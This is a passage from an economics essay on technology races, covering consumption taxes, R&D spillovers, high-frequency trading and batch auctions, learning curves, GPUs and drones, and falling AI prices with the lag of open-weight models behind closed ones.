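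Frank's remedy for positional spending in general is a progressive consumption tax, which works like a charge on pollution. Households would pay tax on what they spend rather than what they earn, at rates that rise with spending. *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax* (McClure and Lee, 2024) lists the rates Frank proposed in 1999, from 20 per cent on the first $40,000 to 70 per cent on spending between $500,000 and $1 million. Frank argues that the rich would lose little, because if everyone bidding for an apartment with a view of the park had less to spend, the same people would still get the same apartments.

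Libertarians have objected to the tax more than to the helmets. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, finds the helmet argument convincing and sees no threat to liberty in it, because anyone who dislikes a league's rules can decline to play, while a federal tax is harder to escape. The reviewer suggests letting only wealthy people vote on the tax, to see whether they agree that it costs them nothing. This is a good idea, but wealthy voters might reject the tax simply to avoid paying for other people's benefits. The vote would better test whether they want to escape the race if the revenue went back to the wealthy in equal shares.

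*Robert Frank's Reply* answers an earlier critic, the economist David Friedman. Frank points out that private firms usually pay their best workers less than the value of what they produce, and their weakest workers more. In effect, the best workers buy their high rank from colleagues who accept a low one. People can change employers but can't leave and re-form whole societies, so Frank thinks redistributive taxes should imitate the bargain they would have struck if they could. Friedman also argued that if rank matters so much, most Americans should have opposed programmes to reduce poverty. Frank replies that people compare themselves with those nearby, and that beggars envy other beggars rather than millionaires.

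Friedman pointed out a difficulty with that reply in *My Response to Robert Frank's Reply*. If comparisons are local, a suburban family does not harm a poor family across the city by outranking it, so rank gives no reason to tax one for the benefit of the other. This seems right about redistribution, but there is still a narrower case for a tax that discourages similar people from outbidding each other.

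McClure and Lee make a different objection, which matters more for technology. They argue that rich people who buy new products early pay for the experiments that later make those products cheap. A Model T Ford cost $850 in 1909 and about $260 in 1924, and a heavy tax on luxuries might have stopped its development while it was still expensive. Frank had answered a similar criticism in 2006 by saying that the tax would move spending from consumption to investment, leaving more money for research. McClure and Lee respond that manufacturers learn what is worth inventing from what consumers buy. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably varies by product. For example, builders learn little from selling a bigger house, but manufacturers may learn a great deal from selling the first mobile phones.

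### What research is worth to everyone else

All these mechanisms lead to too much effort if the benefits stay with the competitors. Most attempts to measure the benefits of research have found that they spread beyond the competitors. Doraszelski cites a 1977 study of 17 industrial innovations, in which the median return was 56 per cent to society and 25 per cent to the innovating firm. But case studies tend to cover successful inventions and leave out most of the research that led nowhere.

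In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used data on American firms to separate two effects of one firm's research on others. Firms that work on similar technologies can learn from it, while firms that sell similar products can lose customers to it. Two firms may use similar technologies but sell different products, or the reverse, so the researchers could distinguish the effects by comparing the fields in which firms patented with the markets in which they sold. They found that the gains from learning outweighed the losses from rivalry, and that the return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that did it.

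*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and nearly tripled the number of firms. It estimated the return on an additional dollar of research at 57.7 per cent for society and 13.6 per cent for the firm. It also found signs of racing. A firm whose rivals in the same product market had accumulated 10 per cent more research spent 5.4 per cent more on research relative to its sales, which resembles the reaction term in Richardson's equations. Research by those rivals also lowered the firm's market value and reduced its patents. On average, though, the knowledge that spilled over to other firms was worth more than the rivals lost. The size of these spillovers is less certain than their existence. When the study used changes in tax credits to isolate causal effects, the estimated effect of other firms' technology on productivity hardly changed,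 but the effect on market value fell by two-thirds.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoided tracing individual spillovers by looking at the whole economy. Their ratio of benefits to costs is

(g / r) / (x / y)

Here g is the yearly growth in income per person that research produces, r is the discount rate, and x/y is the share of national income that goes to research. The calculation for the United States uses 1.8 per cent for g and 2.7 per cent for x/y, so at a discount rate of 5 per cent, a dollar of research returns about $13. This allows for much of the waste that Loury described, because national income leaves out sales that moved from one firm to another, and total research spending includes duplicated and failed projects.

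It does assume that research causes all the growth. A more cautious version in Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020) sets costs about two and a half times as high and still gives a ratio of 5.3. But this is an average over all research, which is a more serious limitation for judging races. A few discoveries like the transistor can make the average very high even if the tenth laboratory to chase the same drug adds almost nothing. The estimates by Lucking and colleagues are more relevant because they concern additional spending, but they too combine thousands of projects.

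### How much competition is best for innovation

If a monopolist has no rival to hurry it, and a firm with countless imitators can't earn back the cost of research, the most inventive industries may be somewhere in between. Loury mentioned in 1979 that earlier studies had pointed this way. The best-known evidence is in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who followed British industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were and innovation by patents, giving more weight to the patents that later inventors cited most. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, a pattern economists call the *inverted U*.

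In their explanation, the effect of competition on innovation depends on how far apart the firms are. Level firms earn little when competition is fierce, so they innovate to escape it. Fierce competition discourages a firm that is well behind, because catching up would bring it only the same low profits. More competition also makes close races rarer, since level firms work harder to pull ahead, and beyond some point the discouragement outweighs the incentive to escape.

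Later tests support the explanation for the British curve better than the curve itself. Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis on American manufacturers in 2013 and found a mildly negative relation instead of an inverted U. Hashmi suggested that American industries had wider gaps between leaders and followers, in which case the theory would predict this result. In 2018, Aghion and other colleagues tested the question in a laboratory, where they could vary competition directly. Players who were level with their rivals invested more in research when competition increased, while players who were behind invested less, especially when they had little time left to catch up. The British curve therefore cannot be used to find the best number of firms for a given industry. Knowing whether the leading firms are close in technology is probably more useful than knowing how many there are.

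### When a race is wasteful, useful or too slow

In the two-firm example, the race is *wasteful* if the discovery is worth less than about $220 million to society, because the public would be better off if the firms planned together and took their 2.5 years. Between $220 million and $450 million, the firms still hurry more than they should, but the race is *useful* because their joint plan would be slower than the public needs. Above $450 million, even the race is *too slow*, and there is a case for subsidising research. The exact figures depend on the interest rate and on how much extra spending speeds up the work. But an excessive race can still be better than letting competitors agree on a pace, which is one reason to be wary when they ask to do so.

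Wasteful races are most likely where the winner takes nearly everything and the rivals are after the same thing. The race to trade shares a few millionths of a second sooner is a nearly pure example. Doraszelski gives another example, in which firms surround an invention with extra patents mainly to keep others out. Races are more likely to be too slow when others can easily copy the result or build on it. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research benefits others less, because it is more often in technical niches where few can use it.

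None of these calculations includes accidents. In Loury's model, the only cost of speed is money, and the discovery is equally good whenever it arrives. But if firms go faster by testing less, a quick discovery may be worth less than a slow one, or may do harm. High average returns to past research don't rule this out. Models of AI races include this danger.

People can misjudge a race by looking only at the prize, because a firm can lose far more from a delay than society does. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a year's delay to a discovery worth $100 million costs society about $10 million. If two firms are competing for that discovery, a firm that takes a year longer may lose the whole $100 million to its rival.

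## High-speed stock trading: a race that was measured and a rule proposed to end it

In most industries it is hard to separate what firms spend on beating each other from what they spend on making something useful. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within tiny fractions of a second, is an exception. Exchanges record traders' messages so precisely that economists have been able to count the races, identify the losers and estimate what winning was worth. Some of those economists have also proposed a change in exchange rules that would remove almost all the profit from winning.

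### How an exchange creates a prize for speed

Trading on most exchanges depends on *quotes*, standing offers to buy or sell a share at a stated price. Many quotes come from *market makers*, firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They earn money from the gap between the two prices, called the *spread*. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

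Suppose a market maker in New York offers to sell shares in a fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for $100.00 each. In Chicago, the price of a futures contract on the same index suddenly jumps, and every trader watching can work out that the fund is now worth $100.05. Within a few thousandths of a second:

1. The market maker sends a message to cancel the $100.00 offer, which is now too cheap.
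2. Other traders send orders to buy at $100.00 before the offer disappears.
3. The exchange handles whichever message arrives first. If it is the cancellation, nobody trades. If it is a buyer's order, that buyer gains 5 cents a share at the market maker's expense.
4. The messages that arrive too late fail.

Traders call this sniping, and economists call it *latency arbitrage*, latency being the delay before a message arrives. It requires no secret information. If ten firms are equally fast and one of them, the market maker, made the offer, the other nine all try to snipe it, so the market maker loses nine times out of ten. Market makers widen their spreads to cover these losses, so investors who trade for ordinary reasons pay for them.

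Budish, Cramton and Shim studied this pair of investments in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013). The two prices moved together almost perfectly over an hour or a minute but were almost unrelated over a thousandth of a second. About a thousand opportunities for sniping arose on an average day, and a year's opportunities were worth about $75 million in total.

Firms paid a great deal to be first. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. One observer said that anybody trading in both markets "has to be on this line, or they're dead". By 2013 microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds, and the cable was obsolete.

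All this investment did not compete the profit away. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, yet the typical profit from catching one stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities depended almost entirely on how much prices were moving. Faster equipment changes which trader is first, but the winner's gain depends on the size of the price jump. When one firm buys a faster link and the others match it, their relative positions are unchanged and they have all paid for the links. Prices in New York do catch up with Chicago a few milliseconds sooner, but that can hardly matter to anyone deciding whether a company is worth owning.

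### Counting the races in London

Ordinary market data show trades and standing quotes, so they don't show traders who arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) identified these traders using messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which included failed attempts to trade or cancel. Britain's financial regulator had used its legal powers to request the 2.2 billion messages, which covered 43 trading days in 2015 and shares in 350 large companies.

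The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together, never more than half a millisecond apart, that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

The average company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 per cent of races, the winning message reached the exchange after the losing one and won only because of random delays inside the exchange's system. A day's races in one company's shares took up 0.043 seconds in total but accounted for about 22 per cent of the trading by value.

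An average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth showed a loss one second later. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and also made most of the failed attempts. They did about 80 per cent of the sniping by value but had posted only 42 per cent of the quotes that snipers hit, so on balance they took money from everyone else.

Race profits came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of 1 per cent) of the value of trading outside the races, or about 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Investors were paying a little over 3 basis points for liquidity, the ability to trade at once, so Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending the races would cut this cost by 17 per cent. Michael Lewis had written in *Flash Boys* that the market was rigged, while a lobbyist for high-frequency traders had called widespread latency arbitrage a myth. The figures partly support both views, because a large fund would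 notice the cost but a household saving for retirement hardly would.

The prize was worth about £60 million a year in Britain. Extending the calculation to stock markets worldwide gave about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages had to be to count as a race. The worldwide figure is the least certain of the results, because it applies a pattern from nine weeks in London to the rest of the world. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, which have similar races. The $5 billion is the amount firms compete for, and the waste is only what they spend on cables, equipment and skilled people to win it.

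If the six firms that win most of the races agreed to stop buying faster equipment, a seventh firm, or any of the six that cheated, could still buy it and win the races the others gave up, just as other drivers would fill the space left on Schelling's crowded roads. Such an agreement is therefore less feasible than the small number of firms may suggest.

### Auctions instead of a queue

The proposed remedy is the *frequent batch auction*. The exchange collects orders for a short interval without showing them to anyone, then matches them all at once at the single price where supply meets demand. The 2013 draft suggested an auction every second, and the published version, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), suggested one every tenth of a second.

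In the fund example, the market maker would now have until the end of the interval to cancel the $100.00 offer. Being slightly slower than the snipers would matter only if the Chicago price jumped so close to the auction that a sniper could still get a message in and the market maker could not. If a firm is faster by δ and the interval lasts τ, its advantage matters for only a fraction δ/τ of price jumps. With auctions every tenth of a second, a lead of 10 microseconds, which is enough to win many of the London races, would matter for one jump in 10,000.

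Even in that rare case, the snipers would have to compete on price. A bid of $100.00 for the fund would lose to a bid of $100.01, and competition would raise the price close to $100.05. The market maker would then receive about what the shares were worth, and the snipers would gain almost nothing.

The rule removes the temptation that makes the traders' race a prisoner's dilemma, so no firm has to promise to slow down and nobody has to inspect its computers. A firm could still build a faster link, but it would be paying for an advantage it could rarely use. The naval treaties limited the number of battleships but left the value of an extra one unchanged, so the signatories had to worry about cheating.

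### Why exchanges have mostly kept the race going

Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that an exchange offering auctions would attract business by saving investors money, but that the large exchanges have a reason not to offer them. American exchanges earn an average of only $0.0001 a share from each side for trading itself. Any exchange can trade any listed share, and the rules forbid exchanges from executing a trade at a worse price than another exchange is showing. An exchange that raised its trading fee would therefore quickly lose customers.

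Exchanges earn more from selling speed than from trading fees. Only Nasdaq can rent out space next to Nasdaq's computers or sell Nasdaq's fastest price feed, and firms that race on Nasdaq need both. The three main American exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from such services in 2015, several times what they earned from trading fees. Budish and colleagues put the figure for 2022 at $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion.

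In their model, the first exchange to switch to auctions wins the market and can charge for the improvement. Other exchanges then copy it, competition pushes trading fees back to zero, and by that time none of them has any speed left to sell. The exchanges are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, in which they cooperate by keeping the traders' race going. Repeated play can sustain this cooperation, but here it harms the public. An exchange will stay with the existing system if

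ρ × D ≤ S

Here D is what the exchange would earn each year as the only one with auctions, and S is what it earns each year from selling speed. The term ρ measures the exchange's head start as the share of the present value of an endless yearly income that would arrive before rivals copied the auctions. If D is $400 million and the interest rate is 5 per cent, an exchange that earns $20 million a year from speed would need a head start of about one year to gain from switching to auctions, while one that earns $100 million would need about six.

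The record so far fits the prediction that small exchanges and newcomers have the most to gain. In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange, which had very little business to lose, proposed an *asymmetric speed bump*, which delays orders aimed at existing quotes but not the messages that cancel those quotes. This gives market makers time to cancel a quote before someone trades against it. Larger exchanges opposed the proposal. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. IEX, a newcomer approved as an exchange in 2016, also set out to protect investors from faster traders, but its design deals with only some kinds of latency arbitrage.

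A regulator could require auctions. But in 2014 the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was wary of choosing the best trading speed for everybody and hoped that exchanges would compete to solve the problem. Budish and colleagues suggest a smaller step, forbidding other exchanges to copy the first exchange to adopt auctions for a limited time. By their rough calculation, one or two years might be enough. The SEC moved a little in this direction in 2019, when it invited new market designs for rarely traded shares and signalled that it might give innovators some exclusivity. Large investors could also pay for an auction exchange themselves, but each loses so little per trade that it probably has other priorities.

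### What happened in Taiwan

The best real-world evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which moved the other way in March 2020, from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar Korean ones, to allow for the start of the pandemic. The cost to market makers of trading just before prices moved against them rose by 36.4 per cent, as the theory predicts. Their other costs and profits combined fell by 10.9 per cent, possibly because they could adjust their holdings at any moment. On balance, the spread that investors actually paid rose by 5.1 per cent. The two effects cancelled out in the less frequently traded shares.

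Trading volume also rose, probably because snipers were trading more. Exchanges earn more when volume rises, which gives them another reason to prefer continuous trading even if it costs investors more.

Steinert (2022), in *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same switch. He worked for Citadel Securities, a large trading firm with an interest in the answer. He reported that the number of shares on offer at the five best prices more than doubled, and that spreads in the most heavily traded shares narrowed by about 8 per cent. He mostly compared Taiwan before and after the switch, and compared it with Hong Kong on volume and volatility but not on spreads, so the Korean comparison is better evidence about trading costs. It is still not conclusive, because auctions have no standing quotes and Indriawan and colleagues had to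 infer the earlier spreads from the orders left over after each auction.

We can also learn little from Taiwan about auctions every tenth of a second, which would be fifty times as frequent as the ones it gave up. Longer waits between auctions do seem to make trading worse. Between 2010 and 2014 the exchange had shortened its interval from 25 seconds to 5, and Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that trading improved overall. Much more frequent auctions might protect market makers while keeping nearly all the convenience of continuous trading, but no large exchange has tried them as its main system. Jagannathan, a finance professor at Northwestern University, has called for market experiments to find out why auctions haven't caught on and what academic researchers may be missing.

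Auctions have gained some ground as an option. Cboe, one of the three large American exchange groups, won approval in 2021 to run them on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges. Their volume rose by 109 per cent in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review*. Because the auctions run alongside continuous trading, they give investors a safer place to trade but do not end the race for quotes elsewhere. Speed remains a selling point. In October 2026, industry executives warned trading venues to look beyond headline speed figures when assessing new technology (Jakubowski, 2026, *Exchanges warned against relying on headline latency figures*).

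American regulators have been reconsidering the rule against trading at a worse price than another exchange is showing. At an SEC roundtable in September 2025, Cboe argued for keeping it with some changes, according to its *Market Metrics That Matter* (2025). The rule matters for auctions because, in the model, it helps a new exchange with better prices win customers from established ones. Without it, brokers would have less reason to look for those prices, and a small exchange would take a bigger risk by being the first to adopt auctions.

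## How consumer demand and falling costs advance a technology that nobody steers

The speed race in share trading has an obvious prize, and a change in exchange rules could remove most of it. The camera phone developed without a comparable prize. Buyers wanted phones, and their payments helped manufacturers make the next ones better and cheaper. When this happens across a whole industry, a technology can advance quickly for decades without anyone deciding how fast it should go or what it should be for.

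### How sales lower costs

In the late 1950s solar panels cost so much that satellites were almost their only market. As manufacturers made more panels, they learned to make them for less, and the lower costs brought new customers, first the owners of remote lighthouses and telephone relays, then households and power companies. The larger market attracted new manufacturers, many of them Chinese, and their output lowered costs again. Governments sped this up, notably Germany's, which guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, but no government chose the price that panels would eventually reach.

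Economists call the regular fall in unit cost as the total quantity ever produced grows a *learning curve*. Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, described it in 1936 from the production of aeroplanes. His law is

C = C0 × Q^(−b)

Here C0 is the cost of a unit at the start, C is the cost now, and Q is the total quantity ever made, as a multiple of the quantity at the start. The exponent b sets how steeply the cost falls. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines the *learning rate* as the share of the cost that disappears each time total output doubles, or 1 − 2^(−b). Our World in Data's *Learning curve* puts it at 20 per cent for solar panels, so b is about 0.32. A panel that cost $100 at the start would cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten. Ten doublings multiply total output by 1,024, so the later ones need a far bigger market than the early ones.

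The usual explanation, given in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), is that firms gain experience as they make more units, and that experience suggests improvements that cut costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used early data on 62 technologies to predict their later costs with six formulas, and found that Wright's formula did best.

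The main alternative is a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall at a steady rate over time regardless of how much people buy. If total output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20 per cent, costs fall by 20 per cent every two years, so elapsed time predicts costs as well as total output does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that total output tends to grow this steadily, which makes the two laws hard to tell apart. Falling costs can also cause output to grow, because lower prices attract buyers.

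The difference matters to anyone who hopes to slow a technology by not buying it. If costs fall simply with time, a boycott doesn't affect them. Even if Wright's law holds exactly, a small boycott has very little effect. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, if the customers behind 1 per cent of all output had never bought the product, it would cost about 0.3 per cent more. Without the customers behind half of all output, it would cost 25 per cent more. An industry whose output doubles every two years would then reach any given cost two years late. These figures assume that nobody else buys more in response.

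Falling costs are often not enough to keep output doubling at a steady pace. Suppose prices follow costs, which fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of total output, and yearly sales rise by 2 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in price. Each doubling then takes about 28 per cent longer than the one before. For output to keep doubling at regular intervals, sales would have to rise by 3.1 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in price. Few products with a single use have customers who respond that strongly to price. Output can keep up the pace if people find new uses for the product as it gets cheaper, often ones its makers never had in mind.

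### Gamers and deep learning

A *spillover* is knowledge or components made for one purpose that others can use without paying full value for them. A spillover from video games contributed greatly to modern AI.

A computer running a game has to work out the colour of every dot on the screen many times a second. The arithmetic is much the same for each dot, so companies such as Nvidia built graphics chips that did many simple calculations at once. Gamers bought faster chips as games became more detailed, and their money paid for each new generation. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use the chips for other kinds of calculation. Nvidia intended it for scientists and engineers, and for years the investment looked doubtful.

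Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, also consist largely of simple arithmetic repeated on huge tables of numbers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a network called AlexNet to recognise pictures. Training took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each. In that year's main contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Other researchers soon bought graphics chips too. The financial year that ended in January 2023 was the first in which Nvidia earned more from data centres than from gamers.

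Nvidia planned part of this by developing CUDA, without which the chips would have been much harder to use, but the gamers planned none of it. Deep learning would probably have found suitable hardware eventually, but a company designing a chip for it in 2005 would have had almost no customers. Google started using its own AI chips only in 2015, after gaming cards had created a demand for them.

Latecomers also benefited from what others had learned. By 2019, better methods had cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by 97.7 per cent, according to an estimate in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A latecomer could do with one graphics card what would have taken about 44 at the start.

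### Phone parts and war drones

A smartphone contains motion sensors that turn the picture when the user turns the phone, as well as a satellite receiver, a camera, a radio, a light battery and a low-power processor. A small drone needs almost exactly the same parts to stay level, find its way and send back pictures. Chris Anderson, a magazine editor who started a drone company, called drones "the peace dividend of the smartphone wars". Phone makers had ordered the parts in such quantities that they became cheap enough for hobbyists.

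In 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a camera drone that beginners could fly. American farmers, surveyors, police departments and power companies took up DJI's drones, according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. The drones had become a staple of many American industries by the time the US government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

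Armed groups could buy the same products. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from small drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies used them in enormous numbers, first to find targets and then to hit them. A racing drone that costs a few hundred dollars and carries an explosive charge can disable a tank worth millions. Once both armies depended on drones, a deliberate arms race began alongside the emergent one. For example, each side jammed the other's radio signals, then built drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which had no radio signal to jam.

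DJI, the world's largest drone manufacturer, suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. The number of drones in the war kept rising, because resellers still supplied DJI models and workshops in both countries assembled other drones from parts that anyone could order. Those parts were already cheap by then. An earlier suspension might have achieved more, but in 2013 DJI would have had little reason to impose one.

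### A pace that rivals planned together

Chipmakers came closer than most industries to controlling their own pace. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. The industry used his forecast to plan its research cycles, as *The real cost of sequencing* notes. The smooth trend came from a series of separate technologies. Each improved slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so engineers had to have the next one ready before gains from the current one ran out.

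In 1992 the American industry's trade association brought together engineers from competing firms to write a shared roadmap, which became international later in the decade. The roadmap set out what each step of production would have to achieve up to fifteen years ahead, and marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.

Rivals had a good reason to cooperate on the roadmap. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and testing machines from many companies, and a company that finishes its part years before the others has spent its money too early. Their situation was closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, since each was willing to invest as long as it expected the others to, and the roadmap gave them that expectation.

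The roadmap did not hold anyone back. Each chipmaker knew the date its rivals were working towards and could gain by getting there sooner. In the second half of the 1990s, new generations came about every two years instead of the three the roadmap had assumed, and its dates had to be brought forward. Firms that agreed on a slower timetable would have had the same incentive to beat it, and nothing would have stopped them.

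The roadmap also didn't determine what people did with the chips or who could afford to make them. *The real cost of sequencing* cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a 32-fold increase in twenty years. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips at the start of the century, but only a handful were left when the last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016. So staying among the leaders became far more expensive even as the cost of each component fell steeply. Something similar seems to be happening in AI.

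### The price of a given level of AI

*Commoditization* occurs when rival products become interchangeable and compete mainly on price. Developers of AI language models usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. A million tokens of input cost $60 with OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 and $0.10 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, in February 2025. Du (2026) starts from this 600-fold fall in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a study of how unevenly prices have dropped.

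Du sorted models into three price tiers. Prices halved about every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, but showed no clear trend among models that cost more than $5. The method itself produces some of this pattern, because a model whose price drops below $5 is no longer counted in the top tier. The halving times are also rough, because prices within each tier vary so much.

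Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead measured how much it cost to reach a given score on a test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This fall is much steeper than the one Du found because the models in each of Du's tiers were also getting better. The cost of high scores fell fastest. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for scores in the highest band and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest.

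Earlier work by the research group Epoch AI found that prices fell faster, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task. The price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions fell 40-fold a year. Those figures cover an earlier period and measure the price per token. Newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer, so the cost of completing the whole test, which Gundlach and colleagues measured, is a better guide to what a customer pays.

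To find the cause, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than the computing costs. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a wide 90 per cent range for this figure, from about 1.5 to 6.8. One such improvement is to divide a model into parts and use only a few of them at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion for each token.

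Competition has also cut profit margins. OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens for o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Within months DeepSeek offered a similar model, R1, for $0.55. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, because nobody could profit at R1's price if reasoning were inherently expensive to provide. Du may be right, but the argument assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit, and the House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers run heavy losses with state support.

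These studies don't prove that AI follows Wright's law, because they relate prices to dates, not to the total amount of AI that people have used. Much of the improvement came from research, which sales help fund, and less may have come from practice in running the models.

### How far behind the followers are

The *frontier* consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers that build them. Most frontier models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer. The gap between these models and the best open-weight models is one measure of how quickly a new ability becomes a commodity.

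Estimates of how far open AI models lag behind closed ones differ by a factor of about three. Epoch AI uses a general index of capability that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* takes 17 tests separately and counts the months between the first closed model to reach a score and the first open one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares models only on hacking.

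| What the tests cover | Who measured it | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, 2025 | Epoch AI | about 3 months |
| General capability, from January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
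| Hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The private tests probably better reflect how models perform on ordinary work, because public test questions circulate online and developers can train on them, deliberately or not. But researchers often run open models through outside companies to keep private questions secret, and faults in those companies' set-ups can make the models look worse than they are.

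It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has widened since. AISI found the opposite in hacking, where the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and later narrowed. Even then, CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, judged that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

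The averages may hide a cycle. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, a frontier developer jumps ahead with a new method, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says followers can catch up by finding better methods themselves, copying the leaders' methods, or training their own models on the leaders' outputs.

*Finding better methods* is the only one of these that could let a follower overtake the leaders. A shortage of computing power pushes a developer to be efficient, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay higher salaries, and OpenAI and Google made many of the most important discoveries.

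Developers can copy each other faster than one might expect. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several developers had reasoning models within months of o1's release. But leaders can copy followers just as easily, especially when the followers publish their models.

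Training on a rival's outputs, known in the industry as *distillation*, helps followers more than leaders. When DeepSeek used answers from R1 to train a slightly smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that model scored 94 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97, and 62 per cent on science questions, against R1's 72. A version with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 34 per cent on the science questions, so a very small model cannot learn everything from R1's answers. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs several times over but does not make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The House committees go further and attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models through fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI's estimate fits the public evidence better, though that evidence is patchy.

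### American companies and Chinese models

Many customers do not mind using a model that is a few months behind the best. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter's figures overstate their popularity, because most users of closed models such as Anthropic's Claude go to them directly. But large companies have also chosen Chinese models. Thomson Reuters replaced Claude for some document reviews with a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the legal software company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

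The two House committees obtained more detail from three companies, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives many of the figures. Airbnb uses adapted Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one of Moonshot's, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified it. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures for AI would not include their use of these models.

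DoorDash's experience suggests that the models are becoming interchangeable. The company estimated that it could give up most of the models it used almost at once, although replacing one that was built into a larger system would take six months.

The committees see China's government as a driver of this race. They say it promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent, and supports developers with investment funds and subsidised computing. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI system with "international influence". This is good evidence of a deliberate policy on the supply side. On the demand side, each American company seems to have chosen a model that was cheap, adaptable and good enough, without any view about which country should lead. A race can still be emergent when one participant has a strategy, as long as the overall pace depends on many others who do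 not share it.

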